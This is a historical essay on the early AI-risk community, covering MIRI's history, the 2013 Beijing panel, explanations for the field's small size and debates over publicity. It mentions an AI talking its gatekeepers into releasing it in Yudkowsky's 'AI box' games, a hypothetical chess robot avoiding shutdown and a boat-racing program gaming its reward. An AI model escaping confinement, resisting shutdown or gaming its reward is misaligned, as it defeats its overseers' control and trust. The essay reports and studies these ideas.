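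The Institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took this goal seriously at first, and in July 2001 it began developing a programming language called Flare for the project. Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, an idea Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. The Institute published Yudkowsky's long technical document *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001 and cancelled Flare in 2003. It kept its stated purpose until 2006, so for several years it was both warning about superintelligence and officially planning to build one.

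Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim about confinement. In the "AI box" experiments he played an AI that wants to get out, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who can release it. Two gatekeepers released him in 2002 and a third did in 2005, but he later reported losing two more games. These results show that a person can talk some people into opening the box even when they know he wants to get out. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because there were only five games and one of the gatekeepers who released him, Carl Shulman, later joined the Institute's staff.

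The Institute was tiny. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that it needed an executive director and bright programmers. It announced a director, Tyler Emerson, only in March 2004, and a volunteer advocacy director followed a month later. In early 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The following winter Peter Thiel, a technology investor, agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations.

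The Singularity Institute spoke mainly to people who already liked thinking about the far future. It sponsored the transhumanists' annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 it gave talks at Stanford University, a conference on life extension and the Terasem Foundation. In a short position statement, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", the institute dismissed science fiction stories in which robots resent their low status and rebel. It thought the more plausible danger was that AI systems might use scarce resources that people need to survive.

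### Summits, LessWrong and money

From 2006 to 2012 the Institute held the annual Singularity Summit, where AI researchers and futurists spoke to members of the public. This was its main attempt to reach a wider audience. But people could enjoy a talk about the Singularity without learning about alignment, such as why a chess robot would avoid shutdown. In 2012, for example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave a talk that combined the intelligence explosion with multiple universes and the idea that people may be living in a simulation. The Institute later featured the talk in its newsletter.

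Yudkowsky built a second audience by writing for the blog *Overcoming Bias* from 2006 and for LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. His long series of essays there dealt mostly with how to reason well. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits Michael Vassar, a former president, with turning "mostly just internet discussions" into communities in New York and the Bay Area. These communities later supplied staff and donors. They were less interested in their predecessors. When Muehlhauser posted his timeline in 2012, the cryptographer Wei Dai replied that most readers probably did not care much for history and that it might not have been worth his time. Muehlhauser answered that he had been looking for a good idea he had not met elsewhere, and had found none.

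The newsletter gives some idea of MIRI's size. In the winter of 2012 to 2013, MIRI was trying to raise $115,000, which a matching offer would double to $230,000, and it had reached $93,000. It also received $40,000 a month of free advertising from Google. At face value, five months of this advertising were worth almost as much as the full $230,000, but it could not be used to pay researchers. The budget had nearly doubled between 2009 and 2011. MIRI also reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all its previous years combined, which was good for one year but implies that it had published very little in its first eleven.

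In December 2012 the Singularity Institute completed the sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and put most of the money into a fund for Friendly AI researchers. It then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and shifted its effort from outreach to mathematical research.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 to study all kinds of existential risk, and it gave people who worried about AI a place in a university where philosophers would read their work. In 2012, Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees co-founded a second academic group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Like FHI, it studied pandemics and other dangers as well as AI.

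These groups overlapped in people and money. Tallinn spoke at the Summit, and MIRI sent some of its own potential donors to FHI in 2014, when FHI needed money more than MIRI did. A newcomer who heard the argument from people in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley could not count this as three independent confirmations, because they all belonged to one circle.

### What AI researchers said

Most people who built AI systems had no contact with this circle, but their professional society considered the question once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, and its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They wanted research on how to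 understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that fewer of them would do unexpected things.

The panel also suggested outreach, but with the opposite message to MIRI's. In their interim report, its chairs proposed explaining to people outside the field why radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists were comfortable. This was the considered opinion of experienced researchers, and it would be wrong to say that AI experts were alarmed in 2009. However, the panel was not a survey of the field. Its members were judging how likely these outcomes were, and they did not prove that a capable system with a bad goal would be safe.

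Russell raised the subject again in August 2013 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing, where he chaired a 90-minute panel called *The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?* The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a recent AAAI president; Anders Sandberg of FHI; Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car; and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. Later that month, Bryson (2013) wrote down what she remembered of the panel in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*.

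The speakers disagreed about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Bryson accepted that people predict mass destruction much more often than it happens, but pointed out that whole cultures and species have disappeared. When one of the optimists objected that each of these disasters killed only one group, she answered that "groups are getting bigger."

Somebody in the audience then asked what the panel was recommending. As Bryson recalled, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as scientists had done over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Thrun was very optimistic and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid. Bryson advised building AI that neither suffers from being subordinate nor wants to dominate. This would prevent a rebellion out of resentment, but it would not help with Omohundro's chess robot, which avoids shutdown without caring about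 its status.

The session was on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and Bryson had wondered whether anyone would come. The hall was full, which it hadn't been for many of the main lectures. She concluded that AI researchers "really care about this topic". They were at least curious about it, but attending a 90-minute session doesn't mean they went on to work on it.

### How many people worked on it?

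The best figures come from June 2015, when Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's director, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI had three researchers and that a fourth would join in August. He said a few other people were working directly on the technical problems, and named Russell and FHI's Stuart Armstrong. Asked whether anyone outside MIRI was trying to develop a theory of highly reliable advanced agents, he answered "not to my knowledge".

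That makes five people in 2015, after a year of publicity and new funding. Probably no more than about five people did technical research in 2013, since MIRI was only then turning to it. A wider count should include people who worked on the philosophy of the problem, forecasting or strategy. Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, Sandberg and a few others at FHI spent part of their time on AI, and Muehlhauser and several colleagues at MIRI wrote about the risk or raised money to study it. With Omohundro and a handful of other independent or academic authors, the total is roughly 10 to 20.

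This is an estimate from names and job descriptions, because nobody counted at the time. It may be too high, since FHI's staff also worked on other risks. It leaves out people who attended a MIRI workshop or wrote about AI on LessWrong in their spare time, and including all of them could easily double it. Even 40 people would have been a small fraction of the audience that filled the hall in Beijing.

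## Why did the discussion stay so small?

In 2013 AI researchers filled a hall in Beijing to hear about the risk, but perhaps only 10 to 20 people in the world worked on it. About four in ten Americans had expected more harm than good from AI since at least 1987, though very few of them could have given the researchers' reasons. Different causes probably kept scientists from working on the problem and the public from learning the argument behind its fear. The usual explanations are the lack of any accident, researchers' memories of earlier failures, the idea's association with futurists and films, the low standing of its advocates, and ordinary errors of judgement.

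### No accident to report

Public concern about a technology often starts with an event. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, described how scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on news of a hazard and can make it sound more or less serious. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released, yet the accident led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people believe they understand trains but take the small accident as a sign that worse is coming.

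AI was unfamiliar to the public, but it had not caused an accident that drew attention to its risks. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 made news around the world but harmed no one. A 2002 experiment that produced an evolved circuit that worked as a radio interested mainly specialists.

People also find it hard to imagine a disaster that has never happened. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the psychology of error to human extinction, starting with availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, and they treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams prevent small floods, so people take fewer precautions and the average yearly damage goes up. By the same reasoning,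 someone whose worst experience with a computer was a lost file would not think of computers as deadly.

This explains fairly well why the public didn't worry about AI unprompted, but it can't be the full explanation, because the warnings of 2014 reached the news without any accident. Kasperson and colleagues allowed for such cases. They wrote that a message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates may win attention on its own, and that people are more likely to believe a claim when several sources repeat it.

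### A risk that should have been frightening

Research on risk perception seems to predict far more fear of AI than pollsters found. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, judging its risks involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and fatal. *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's standard review of this work, grouped most such qualities under two factors. One is dread, which covers hazards that people cannot control and that could kill many at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

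A superintelligence that kills everybody should score very high on both. But Chapman University's respondents in 2015 feared reptiles more than AI, and only 5% of Britons in 2016 put robots and AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction.

The two results fit together if Slovic's factors describe how people react to a hazard once they have been told about it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, notes that people fear fine-particle air pollution less than scientists think they should, because it is chronic and awareness of it is low. Monmouth's interviewers made respondents aware of the threat by naming it, and 44% then said they were worried. So the factors may explain why this fear was easy to raise, but they don't explain why so few people raised it. Even that explanation is partly a guess, since many people may have thought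 of superintelligence as they did zombies, as frightening only in a film.

Bill Joy's article of 2000 is a useful test of whether the public only needed to hear the warning from somebody respectable. Joy was well known in computing, his article reached a wide audience, and it described uncontrollable machines in terms that should have scored high for dread. Lasting concern did not follow, which suggests that a respectable source was not enough.

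The article apparently didn't cause lasting public fear of AI. It led to no campaign on AI, and loss of control of AI remained a rare subject in the *New York Times*. The surveys have a gap in this period, so they could have missed a rise in fear that lasted a year or two. The attacks of September 2001 also soon gave Americans a more immediate danger to think about.

Kasperson and colleagues stressed the volume of information and the repetition of stories, but Joy's article brought a single burst of attention. No accident followed to give journalists a reason to return to it. Joy also wanted scientists to give up certain research, which left a sympathetic reader with nothing to do. The case suggests that wide reach and a respected author are not enough to sustain a discussion, though it is only one case.

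### Broken promises

Scientists had their own reasons to avoid the subject. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The prediction failed, and funding for AI collapsed twice, first in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, when companies that sold "expert systems" failed to deliver what they had advertised. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Those who had lived through one knew that talk of human-level machines could hurt the field, and some stopped calling their work "artificial intelligence".

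Simon's promise and the warning about superintelligence both involve machines that can do nearly everything, so a researcher who had learned to distrust the promise would probably distrust the warning too. In June 2015 Soares described AI researchers who accepted that good behaviour would not come by default but thought AI was "hundreds and hundreds of years off". He listed the number of AI winters still to come among the most important uncertainties.

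The dates are a problem for this explanation. Samuel dismissed Wiener's warning in 1960, and Good's call for an association to study the danger came to nothing in the early 1970s, before the first AI winter. The winters at most prolonged a silence that had already begun.

When AI started working, researchers had a different reason to keep quiet. In 2026, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who entered the field to take part in the deep learning boom, recalled that its leaders had long been underdogs and dismissed the risk, some of them publicly in 2015, just as their methods were finally succeeding. He thinks that asking whether success might be bad would have spoiled the moment. This is one participant's account, written about a decade later, and he thought the others were wrong. Some of them had serious technical doubts, such as Bengio's about complexity, which need not have come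 from a wish to protect their careers.

The caution that researchers learned from the AI winters had little effect on the public. Most Americans in YouGov's 2014 poll expected scientists to develop full AI one day.

### Futurists and transhumanists

For most of the 2000s, a scientist who looked into the risk would quickly have met transhumanists who hoped to live forever. Yudkowsky wrote his chapter on biases for an academic book that Bostrom was co-editing, but in June 2006 he sent his request for comments, an email headed *Two draft papers*, to the SL4 and Extropian lists and the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list, among others. These were the people he knew, and many were well informed, but an outsider could have taken the risk for a transhumanist belief.

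The best-known person connected with the subject was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the Singularity in 2045 and mostly welcomed it. He drew attention to superintelligence but was a poor advocate for the argument about risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had heard people name Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as impressive supporters of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) found no on-record statement in which either man endorsed its specific views, and their talks at the Singularity Summit led him to think both probably disagreed with it. Kurzweil seemed to him to believe that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions, and Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general.

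Predictions of a coming superhuman power also resemble religious prophecy. At the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, the sociologist James Hughes gave a talk called "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases", about the expectations of apocalypse or paradise found in many cultures. Hughes was himself a leading transhumanist, so he was cautioning his own movement.

People did laugh at the idea. GiveWell (2010) wrote that the risks and benefits of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". This is good evidence because GiveWell was writing at the time and was not trying to raise money for the Institute. But it doesn't show that people laughed because of Kurzweil or the transhumanists, and they might have laughed at anyone who predicted the end of the world. The link with transhumanism is well documented, but the evidence that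 it affected scientists' views consists mostly of impressions.

Science fiction probably affected scientists and the public in opposite ways. Researchers could embarrass themselves by seeming to believe in *The Terminator*, while the film made a machine revolt easy for everyone else to imagine. Yudkowsky complained that reporters recalled the film as if it were a historical precedent. Films may therefore help explain why the public knew so little of the argument for AI risk, even though it had plenty of fear.

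### "Weird AI motivation"

Soares told the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 that journals had rejected a number of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation". Until the previous year, he said, people had seen alignment research as "fairly kooky". If he was right, researchers in the field needed to publish before people would take them seriously, but editors wouldn't publish their work until other people took the subject seriously.

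Soares did not say how many papers were rejected or quote any referee, and authors are not the best judges of why a journal turned them down. He also admitted that MIRI's three researchers had trouble finding time to write, so the short list of publications could be due to few submissions, sceptical editors or both.

Karnofsky's criticism is better evidence, because he was a willing listener. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising use of charitable money, enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays and had read most of what the Institute had published. In May 2012, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would still not recommend the Institute.

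Karnofsky had three main objections. First, he thought that even an AI system its makers believed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that its goal was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't make the driver take it. An AGI could work the same way, as a "tool" that calculates which action would best achieve some aim and reports the answer, whereas an "agent" would carry out the action. Omohundro's chess robot is an agent, and Karnofsky pointed out that Omohundro had included the pursuit of goals in his definition of AI, so his paper could not show that an AGI would have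 to be an agent.

Finally, Karnofsky thought the Institute's work was useful only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. He expected specialised programs to improve steadily and change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would no longer apply. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless at more than 90%.

The objection about tools got the most interesting replies. Yudkowsky answered that getting the mathematics right for a tool would not be much easier than for an agent, even if "tool" sounds safer in English. A systems administrator said that at work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. His point is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a theory about goals. A reliable tool saves more work if it can act by itself,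 so somebody will probably allow it to do so.

Good answers existed, but the Institute had not set them out clearly. Its director, Muehlhauser, generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". If someone as interested as Karnofsky could not find a clear case, a busy professor was unlikely to find one either.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute published little for the size of its staff and spent too much time on blog posts and training in rationality. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. Muehlhauser also accepted the criticism of its past competence. When he became director and called the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

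Some outsiders took the Institute seriously. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, as telling AI developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The remark suggests that this annoyance kept others from making similar endorsements.

But low standing can't explain the whole record. Wiener and Good were both respected in their fields, and neither started a new field. Russell had written a textbook, but that didn't convince everyone either. Krueger recalls that people in his part of machine learning dismissed Russell as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before learning from data. Some researchers would apparently have found a reason to discount anyone who gave the warning.

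### Errors of judgement

Yudkowsky's chapter offers an explanation that could apply to both scientists and the public, which is that people often ignore the size of a disaster. In one study he cites, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep birds out of oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. If people set their price by imagining one oily bird, the death of all humanity may move them little more than the death of a city.

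People also let good feelings about a technology lower their estimate of its dangers. Yudkowsky gave himself as an example. He had expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and at first he felt "not the least anxiety" about it.

In the experiment most relevant to the hall in Beijing, psychologists left people in a room and let smoke come in under the door. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had each acted independently with the same probability, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Each person saw the others sitting calmly and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

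People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if a risk was real, more people weren't doing something about it. He suggested that everybody else might be waiting for an answer to the same question. Krueger's memories of conferences fit this. By about 2016, he says, open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. He would tell strangers that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe their own research. When he asked if they were worried, they said not really. He felt that they thought he was in a cult and that they wanted to change the subject.

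The strangers may simply have thought him mistaken, rather than being influenced by the bystander effect. Yudkowsky himself warned readers to establish the facts before turning to psychology, because anyone who dislikes a true idea can find a bias that seems to explain it. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks.

Some of the errors can also make people overestimate a risk. Adding details to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations between the superpowers than another group gave to the break alone. Karnofsky's third objection was in effect that the Institute's scenario had too many such details. Psychology could therefore explain why people underestimated AI risk,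 or why those warning about it overestimated it.

The biases also aren't specific to AI. Nobody has lived through a nuclear war that ended civilisation, and people neglect the scale of that disaster too, yet nuclear weapons produced mass movements. The obvious difference is Hiroshima, which again suggests that AI drew little attention because it had not caused an accident.

### What changed by 2014

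The timing is a better test of these explanations than any of the psychology. Discussion grew quickly in 2014 and 2015, so whatever had kept it small should have changed by then. Human judgement had not changed, there had still been no disaster, and Kurzweil and the Terminator were as famous as ever. But deep learning had made AI look capable from 2012 onwards, and respected people such as Russell and Hawking had taken up the argument. Soares expected the "weird" motivation to be less of an obstacle to publishing in journals from then on.

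Because these two changes happened at the same time, the dates can't show which mattered more. The careers of Wiener and Good suggest that a strong reputation did little to persuade scientists while the best machines could do no more than play checkers. So the weakness of the machines is probably the main reason so few scientists worked on the problem. After 2000, the main organisation pressing the case made things worse by publishing little and leaving obvious objections unanswered. Memories of the AI winters and embarrassment about transhumanism probably contributed too, but the evidence for both is thinner.

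The best-supported explanation for why so few members of the public discussed the risk is that there had been no accident and no steady supply of warnings from well-known people. MIRI's 2013 decision to prioritise research over outreach probably made little difference to public awareness, because very few people outside its own circle knew MIRI existed.

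## Should researchers have publicised the risk?

The few people who worried about AI disagreed about whether to publicise the risk. Some thought publicity would bring money, researchers and eventually political support. Others expected it to spread a garbled version of the argument, tempt people to build dangerous systems or lead to bad laws. MIRI decided in 2013 to do less outreach, then changed course again ten years later.

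### Why MIRI left the public to others

In mid-2012, Singularity University offered to take over the Singularity Summit, and MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute, decided to cut back on outreach if the deal went through. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that after twelve years of mostly building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He meant that the Institute now had enough supporters to find researchers among them, if it could afford to pay them, not that the public understood the risk.

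MIRI (2013) explained the change that April in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, after consulting more than 20 outside advisers. It doubted that more outreach would add much to what the Summits had already achieved, and it thought others could do outreach better. FHI had recently stepped up its outreach, the new centre at Cambridge was beginning to do the same, and both had the prestige of famous universities. MIRI cited the Cambridge centre's press coverage in November 2012 as an example.

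Neither reason implies that publicity does harm, and the second presupposes that somebody should talk to the public. The Cambridge coverage had drawbacks as well as benefits, though. That month, for example, the technology site CNET ran the headline "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk".

Choosing mathematics also spared MIRI much of the work of persuading other academics. Its research on AI strategy rested on assumptions they might not share, such as the orthogonality thesis, but a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters to society. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers read it and commented within hours. This was an advantage for a tiny organisation, but it did not inform anyone about the risk.

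MIRI's *2013 in Review*, published at the end of that year, distinguished two kinds of outreach. Direct outreach tells people about the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Indirect outreach introduces ideas that may make the problem easier to grasp later, such as careful reasoning, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.

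MIRI's direct outreach in 2013 was small. One organiser's guesses from memory add up to about 195 people at six sets of talks. Two events for supporters attracted about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of MIRI. MIRI invited several well-known journalists to each event, but neither led to a major news story. Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit brought in some donations. MIRI had no specific evidence that the other talks had achieved anything beyond keeping in touch with people it already knew, and it thought talking to strangers about superintelligence at networking events had been practically worthless.

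MIRI blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky appealed directly to people interested in future technology, but their replies to his basic arguments resembled free association. He then tried to reach people who wanted to reason better, through his essays and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction. When someone first helped MIRI, such as by donating or doing research, the review's author usually asked how they had first come across it. By the end of 2013, the most common answer was the Harry Potter story.

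This is decent evidence of where MIRI's helpers came from, but we can't learn much from it about which kind of outreach works better, because MIRI asked only people who had already helped. Suppose 10,000 people read the story and 20 of them donate, while 200 people hear a talk and 4 donate. Donors would name the story five times as often as the talk, although the talk persuaded 2% of its audience and the story only 0.2%. Because MIRI was counting donors and researchers, it would also have missed anyone who understood the argument and told a few friends but never contacted MIRI.

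### The case for a pamphlet

Around the same time, a LessWrong reader argued that MIRI's top priority should be to produce a short, non-technical document or video to persuade people that AI might cause human extinction. The reader argued that MIRI and FHI would probably receive more money if more people were concerned, and that a convincing explanation could reach a million people, while work on a new mathematical result would produce only one theorem.

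The reader also thought that partial success was more useful in persuasion than in research. Each additional person who took the risk seriously would help a little, while an incomplete breakthrough in AI mathematics might even do harm by bringing AGI closer. Finally, the reader expected persuasion to be easier than building a safe AI, since about 20 minutes of conversation had been enough to convince them.

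The last argument is weakened by generalising from someone who was already interested enough to spend time on LessWrong. People can also ask about whatever is bothering them in a conversation, which they can't do with a pamphlet. But the reader sensibly suggested that MIRI could write a draft in plain English, show it to a few people of the kind it wanted to reach, rewrite whatever confused them, and compare two versions to see which worked better. If MIRI believed that only people with training in mathematics or rationality could follow the argument, it should be able to say what data supported that belief.

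MIRI had short explanations on its website, including a list of five theses rewritten using only very common words. The complaint was that nobody seemed to have checked whether these explanations would persuade, say, a management consultant who had never visited LessWrong.

Other LessWrong users disagreed. One said that pamphlets can raise money for wells in Africa but not for MIRI, because its ideas are too strange and their effects too far away. Another asked in reply whether the objector hadn't come to believe in the risk after reading one short paragraph by I. J. Good.

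An AGI researcher thought MIRI was neglecting the people who might build a dangerous AI, a more important audience than the public. They were paying attention but remained unconvinced, and some had proposed their own designs for keeping an AI safe or confined, which MIRI had apparently not discussed with them. This was a good point in 2013, when a handful of developers had far more influence over future AI systems than a million readers of a pamphlet. But MIRI didn't have to choose between the two audiences, because both needed a clear written case. Karnofsky had complained a year earlier that MIRI lacked one.

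There was also a worry that overexposure would discredit the idea, as some users thought had happened to Kurzweil's. If environmental campaigners took it up, the public might file it under hostility to technology. And one user pointed out that people who accept the danger may still do nothing unless they also believe that it is avoidable. (Another wanted Yudkowsky to end his Harry Potter story with an AI destroying the world.)

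None of the replies addressed the request for a test. A few dozen interviews would have shown whether inferential distance was as serious a problem as MIRI believed, and would have cost much less than the $5,000 MIRI expected to spend on each small mathematics workshop.

### Would the public get it wrong?

Four years later, most people in the field still opposed publicity, and they had more reasons than the two MIRI had given. According to the blogger Zach Freitas-Groff's *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the predominant view was that only research was useful for now and that even outreach to elites should wait. Freitas-Groff asked why, and published the answers along with his doubts about them.

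The simplest objection to publicity is that the argument would be distorted. Most people will hear a shortened version second-hand and repeat it less accurately, so after a few retellings "a capable system may pursue a badly specified goal" can easily become "robots will hate us". The subject could then split the public into hostile camps, as climate change has in some countries, and researchers would have to spend their time correcting mistakes.

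Freitas-Groff did not think this made outreach counterproductive. He noted that most people can read and that scientific literacy was rising, and he expected polarisation to come from confrontational campaigns rather than careful and friendly ones. He cited no evidence for this last claim, the most important of the three.

A better reply is that silence did not protect the public from distortion. Many people already feared AI before most researchers had tried to explain anything, and films had shaped how they imagined a disaster. Researchers who stayed quiet left that picture uncorrected. The objection is therefore a good reason to take care over what to publish and with whom, but it does little to justify publishing nothing.

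### Would it start a race?

Another worry was that people would understand the argument but draw the wrong lesson from it, because saying that AI could destroy the world also implies that it could be extraordinarily powerful. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an attention hazard, meaning harm caused by drawing attention to an idea, even if everything said about it is true.

A LessWrong user raised the concern in 2017 that publicity could start an arms race, after watching an episode of *Doctor Who* about an AI that tries to maximise smiles. The user reasoned that world leaders would not compete to build AGI as long as they associated it with the Terminator and thought it laughable. If they came to believe that whoever built it first could take over the world, they might race to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. On this view, it might be better if the subject remained something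 of a joke.

The objection that publicity could start an AI race conflicts with the objection that it would distort the risk. A headline about killer robots misleads readers, but it is unlikely to start a race because it helps keep people from taking the subject seriously. A clear explanation avoids the distortion but makes a race more likely, so someone who holds both objections has to decide which outcome is worse.

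Other users replied that warnings would also draw people into safety research, that advocates were publicising the risk and not the capability, and that leaders who understood the danger might cooperate. The most useful reply was that far more people already cared about AI in general than about its risks, so publicity would add proportionally more to the smaller group. Suppose 10 people work on safety, 1,000 are trying to build AGI, and publicity brings 100 newcomers to each side. The number working on safety grows elevenfold, while the number trying to build AGI grows by a tenth.

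The user it answered, who had suggested that warnings might start an arms race, was less sure, because most people in AI were not thinking about AGI at all. If only 50 people were seriously trying to build it, the same 100 newcomers would triple the effort. A government that decided to race could hire more than those 150 people. The reply works for individual recruits but doesn't cover a government race, which people feared most.

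Past cases gave little guidance. Atomic scientists warned the public about nuclear weapons after the Second World War but did not prevent an arms race. As the users noted, though, that is a single case, and the bomb already existed when the warnings began. By 2017 there was also the example of OpenAI, whose founders had taken warnings about AI seriously and responded by starting a laboratory to build it.

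A compromise was to tell only the people close to building AGI. They could change what they built, and governments would have less reason to take an interest. But researchers might not be persuaded. In the same discussion, an anonymous user who claimed to be an AI researcher had read the arguments and found them unconvincing. The user wanted advocates to stop taking up researchers' time until they could show working code that had become dangerous by accident.

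Someone replied with the example of a boat-racing program that OpenAI had trained, which collected points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. The researcher was unimpressed, arguing that engineers already deal with faulty software through testing, insurance and liability law, and that a boat going in circles is nothing like a machine that kills everyone.

That was a fair criticism of the evidence available in 2017, but the only fully convincing demonstration that an AI can overpower humanity would be an AI doing so. MIRI (2024) later gave this as one reason for not making its own demonstrations of alarming AI abilities, though it supported other groups that demonstrated weaker versions. Researchers can reasonably ask for separate evidence of each step, but if they accept only the full catastrophe as proof, they will learn of the risk too late.

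### Nothing to ask for, and too early to ask

Even if a campaign had persuaded a million people in 2017, it is unclear what they should have asked their governments to do. Freitas-Groff reported that nobody yet knew how to program an AI to be safe, so there was little to say to a politician. Somebody had told him that working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. Regulation might also backfire, because strict rules would hold back the developers who cared about ethics while less scrupulous ones carried on in countries with weaker laws.

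He granted that regulation might do harm, but pointed out that people say the same about rules for most industries, and that the rules are often worth having anyway. He also thought one could ask the main developers to coordinate and governments to regulate autonomous weapons, which already existed. He thought a complete ban on these weapons made little sense, but that the institutions governments set up to regulate them might be useful later.

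The first objection holds only if a technical solution is the only possible policy. A voter can ask for more research on reactor safety, or oppose building a reactor nearby, without knowing how to make one safe. Russell and his colleagues asked for research money in 2015 without claiming to know what the research would find. However, a campaign for a few more research grants would have had little need for a million supporters.

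The argument about timing was better, but it depended on a guess about when AGI would arrive. If AGI had been a century away, most early laws would have regulated the wrong machines. Less than six years after Freitas-Groff wrote, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They may have been wrong about the danger, but people who had waited until the subject was urgent to learn how to explain it had very little time to practise.

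Another political worry didn't depend on timing. A LessWrong user suggested that governments might exploit fear of AI to take away people's freedoms, as they had exploited fear of terrorism and drugs. The more likely this is, the more it matters that the public knows the actual argument for AI risk, because people who fear AI without knowing why will find it hard to tell a useful law from a pretext.

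### Crying wolf

By mid-2023 the risk was getting publicity, and some people who had wanted this were uneasy. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who took the risk seriously, warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. The contributor thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but press reports gave the impression that it was imminent.

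The contributor imagined the year 2028. AI has brought many benefits and some serious but ordinary harms, it has not come close to causing extinction, and the alarm of 2023 looks silly. People compare that alarm to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book famous for warning that economic growth would end in collapse. The most dangerous period is just beginning, but the politicians who embarrassed themselves by raising the alarm in 2023 are reluctant to speak up again.

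This can happen even if the original warning was sound. Someone who correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 20% will appear wrong four times out of five. The contributor advised saying plainly that nobody knows when the danger will come, cooperating with people who work on the present harms of AI, and not mistaking a run of good publicity for lasting agreement.

One reader thought it unlikely that people in 2033 would look back on 2023 as a false alarm, because AI would still be doing impressive new things. The contributor agreed that this was a strong reply. But another reader warned that if AI became steadily more impressive and did no great harm, people would conclude that the worriers had been wrong about a wonderful technology.

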